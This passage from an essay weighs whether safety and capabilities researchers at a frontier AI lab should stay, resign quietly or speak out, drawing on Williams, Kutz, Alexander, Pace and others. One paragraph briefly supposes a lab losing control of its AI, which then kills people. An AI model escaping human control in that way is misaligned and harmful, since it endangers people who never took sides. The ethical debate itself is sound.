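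Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, and four days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing. But the Hugging Face attack and the Pacing the Frontier letter had come first, so it is impossible to tell how much one resignation added. Nolan says that dramatic resignations are fairly common in the industry, but that this one differed because people still at Anthropic confirmed some of what Coxon said. Coxon's departure drew attention to his claims, and Hubinger and Marks could back him up as current employees. If all three had left together, the story would have been bigger, but Anthropic would have lost two of its leading safety researchers.

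Resignations probably also have less effect when many people resign, unless so many leave at once that the company can't do its work. A researcher considering becoming the twentieth person to leave with a warning should expect a lower chance of success than Coxon could have expected.

### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Someone who thinks it is wrong to help build the technology won't accept the sums above, because they treat what she does and what her replacement would do as interchangeable. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973 of George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams didn't think the other man's willingness settled the matter, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

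Christopher Kutz developed a related idea in *Complicity* (2000), using the bombing of Dresden. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intended to do his part in destroying the city. On this account, it matters what a safety researcher thinks she is part of. If she stays to help A win the race, she shares in it. That is harder to say of a researcher who only tests models for faults, as an outside evaluator might.

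On this question, thezvi is less absolute than his opening suggests. He says he is not a deontologist, but that racing to build superintelligence seems "rather deontologically evil". He thinks its benefits might still outweigh its harms, in which case people should admit what they are doing. He flatly rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. He also rejects Alexander's comparison between working at a laboratory and paying to use its models, because one customer contributes so little.

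*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the comparisons Alexander used to answer his critics. Alexander considers war evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. In Pace's example, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens starts arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens for their good intentions.

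Pace's example fits the laboratories better in one respect, because a careful laboratory that loses control of its AI could kill people who never took sides, whereas Ukrainian soldiers mainly endanger the army that invaded their country. But Alexander can fairly reply that deserting the better side doesn't protect those people if the worse side then wins. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that we should act in ways that would be good if everybody did the same. Plan C fails this test, because people at every laboratory can believe they are the careful ones.

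### What each answer supports

If professionals owe their duty to their employer, the researcher should take her case to the board and keep A's secrets whether or not she stays. She may resign, since her contract lets her, and on this view she may say that she disagrees with A's strategy, as long as that doesn't break a promise. The same applies to capabilities staff. But a capabilities researcher mustn't stay and secretly work slowly, because A is paying for effort that she is only pretending to make.

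For staff who put their country first, the choice depends on which danger to their fellow citizens is greater. If a rival state with better AI is the greater danger, capabilities staff should stay at A. If A's own models are, staff should tell their government, and they may do more good working for it than for A. They would scrutinize Bengio's invitation more closely because LawZero is in Canada, although Canada is an American ally. Safety staff have more reason to stay whichever danger is greater, because their country needs A's models to be reliable even if it also needs them soon.

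The case for the profession favours speaking openly, whether she stays or leaves, because a silent resignation doesn't show other researchers that they wouldn't be alone in refusing. *safety researchers should take public stance* similarly argues that researchers should say publicly that they support a pause, although one reply doubts that the lack of such statements is what prevents one. Hubinger and Marks did what safety staff who stay should do on this view. A capabilities researcher could explain which work she won't do and why, so that the next person A asks to do it has a precedent.

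On the strong version of the duty to humanity, a researcher at A should choose whichever option she expects to have the best results for humanity, allowing for her own bias. Safety staff will more often have reason to stay, and capabilities staff to leave. On the weak version, a capabilities researcher who believes that A is exposing everyone to an unreasonable risk has to stop contributing to it, even if her replacement would be worse, though she could move to safety work inside A. A safety researcher may stay as long as her work makes people safer. If A began using her results mainly to reassure regulators and release models sooner, she would be in much the same position as the capabilities researcher.
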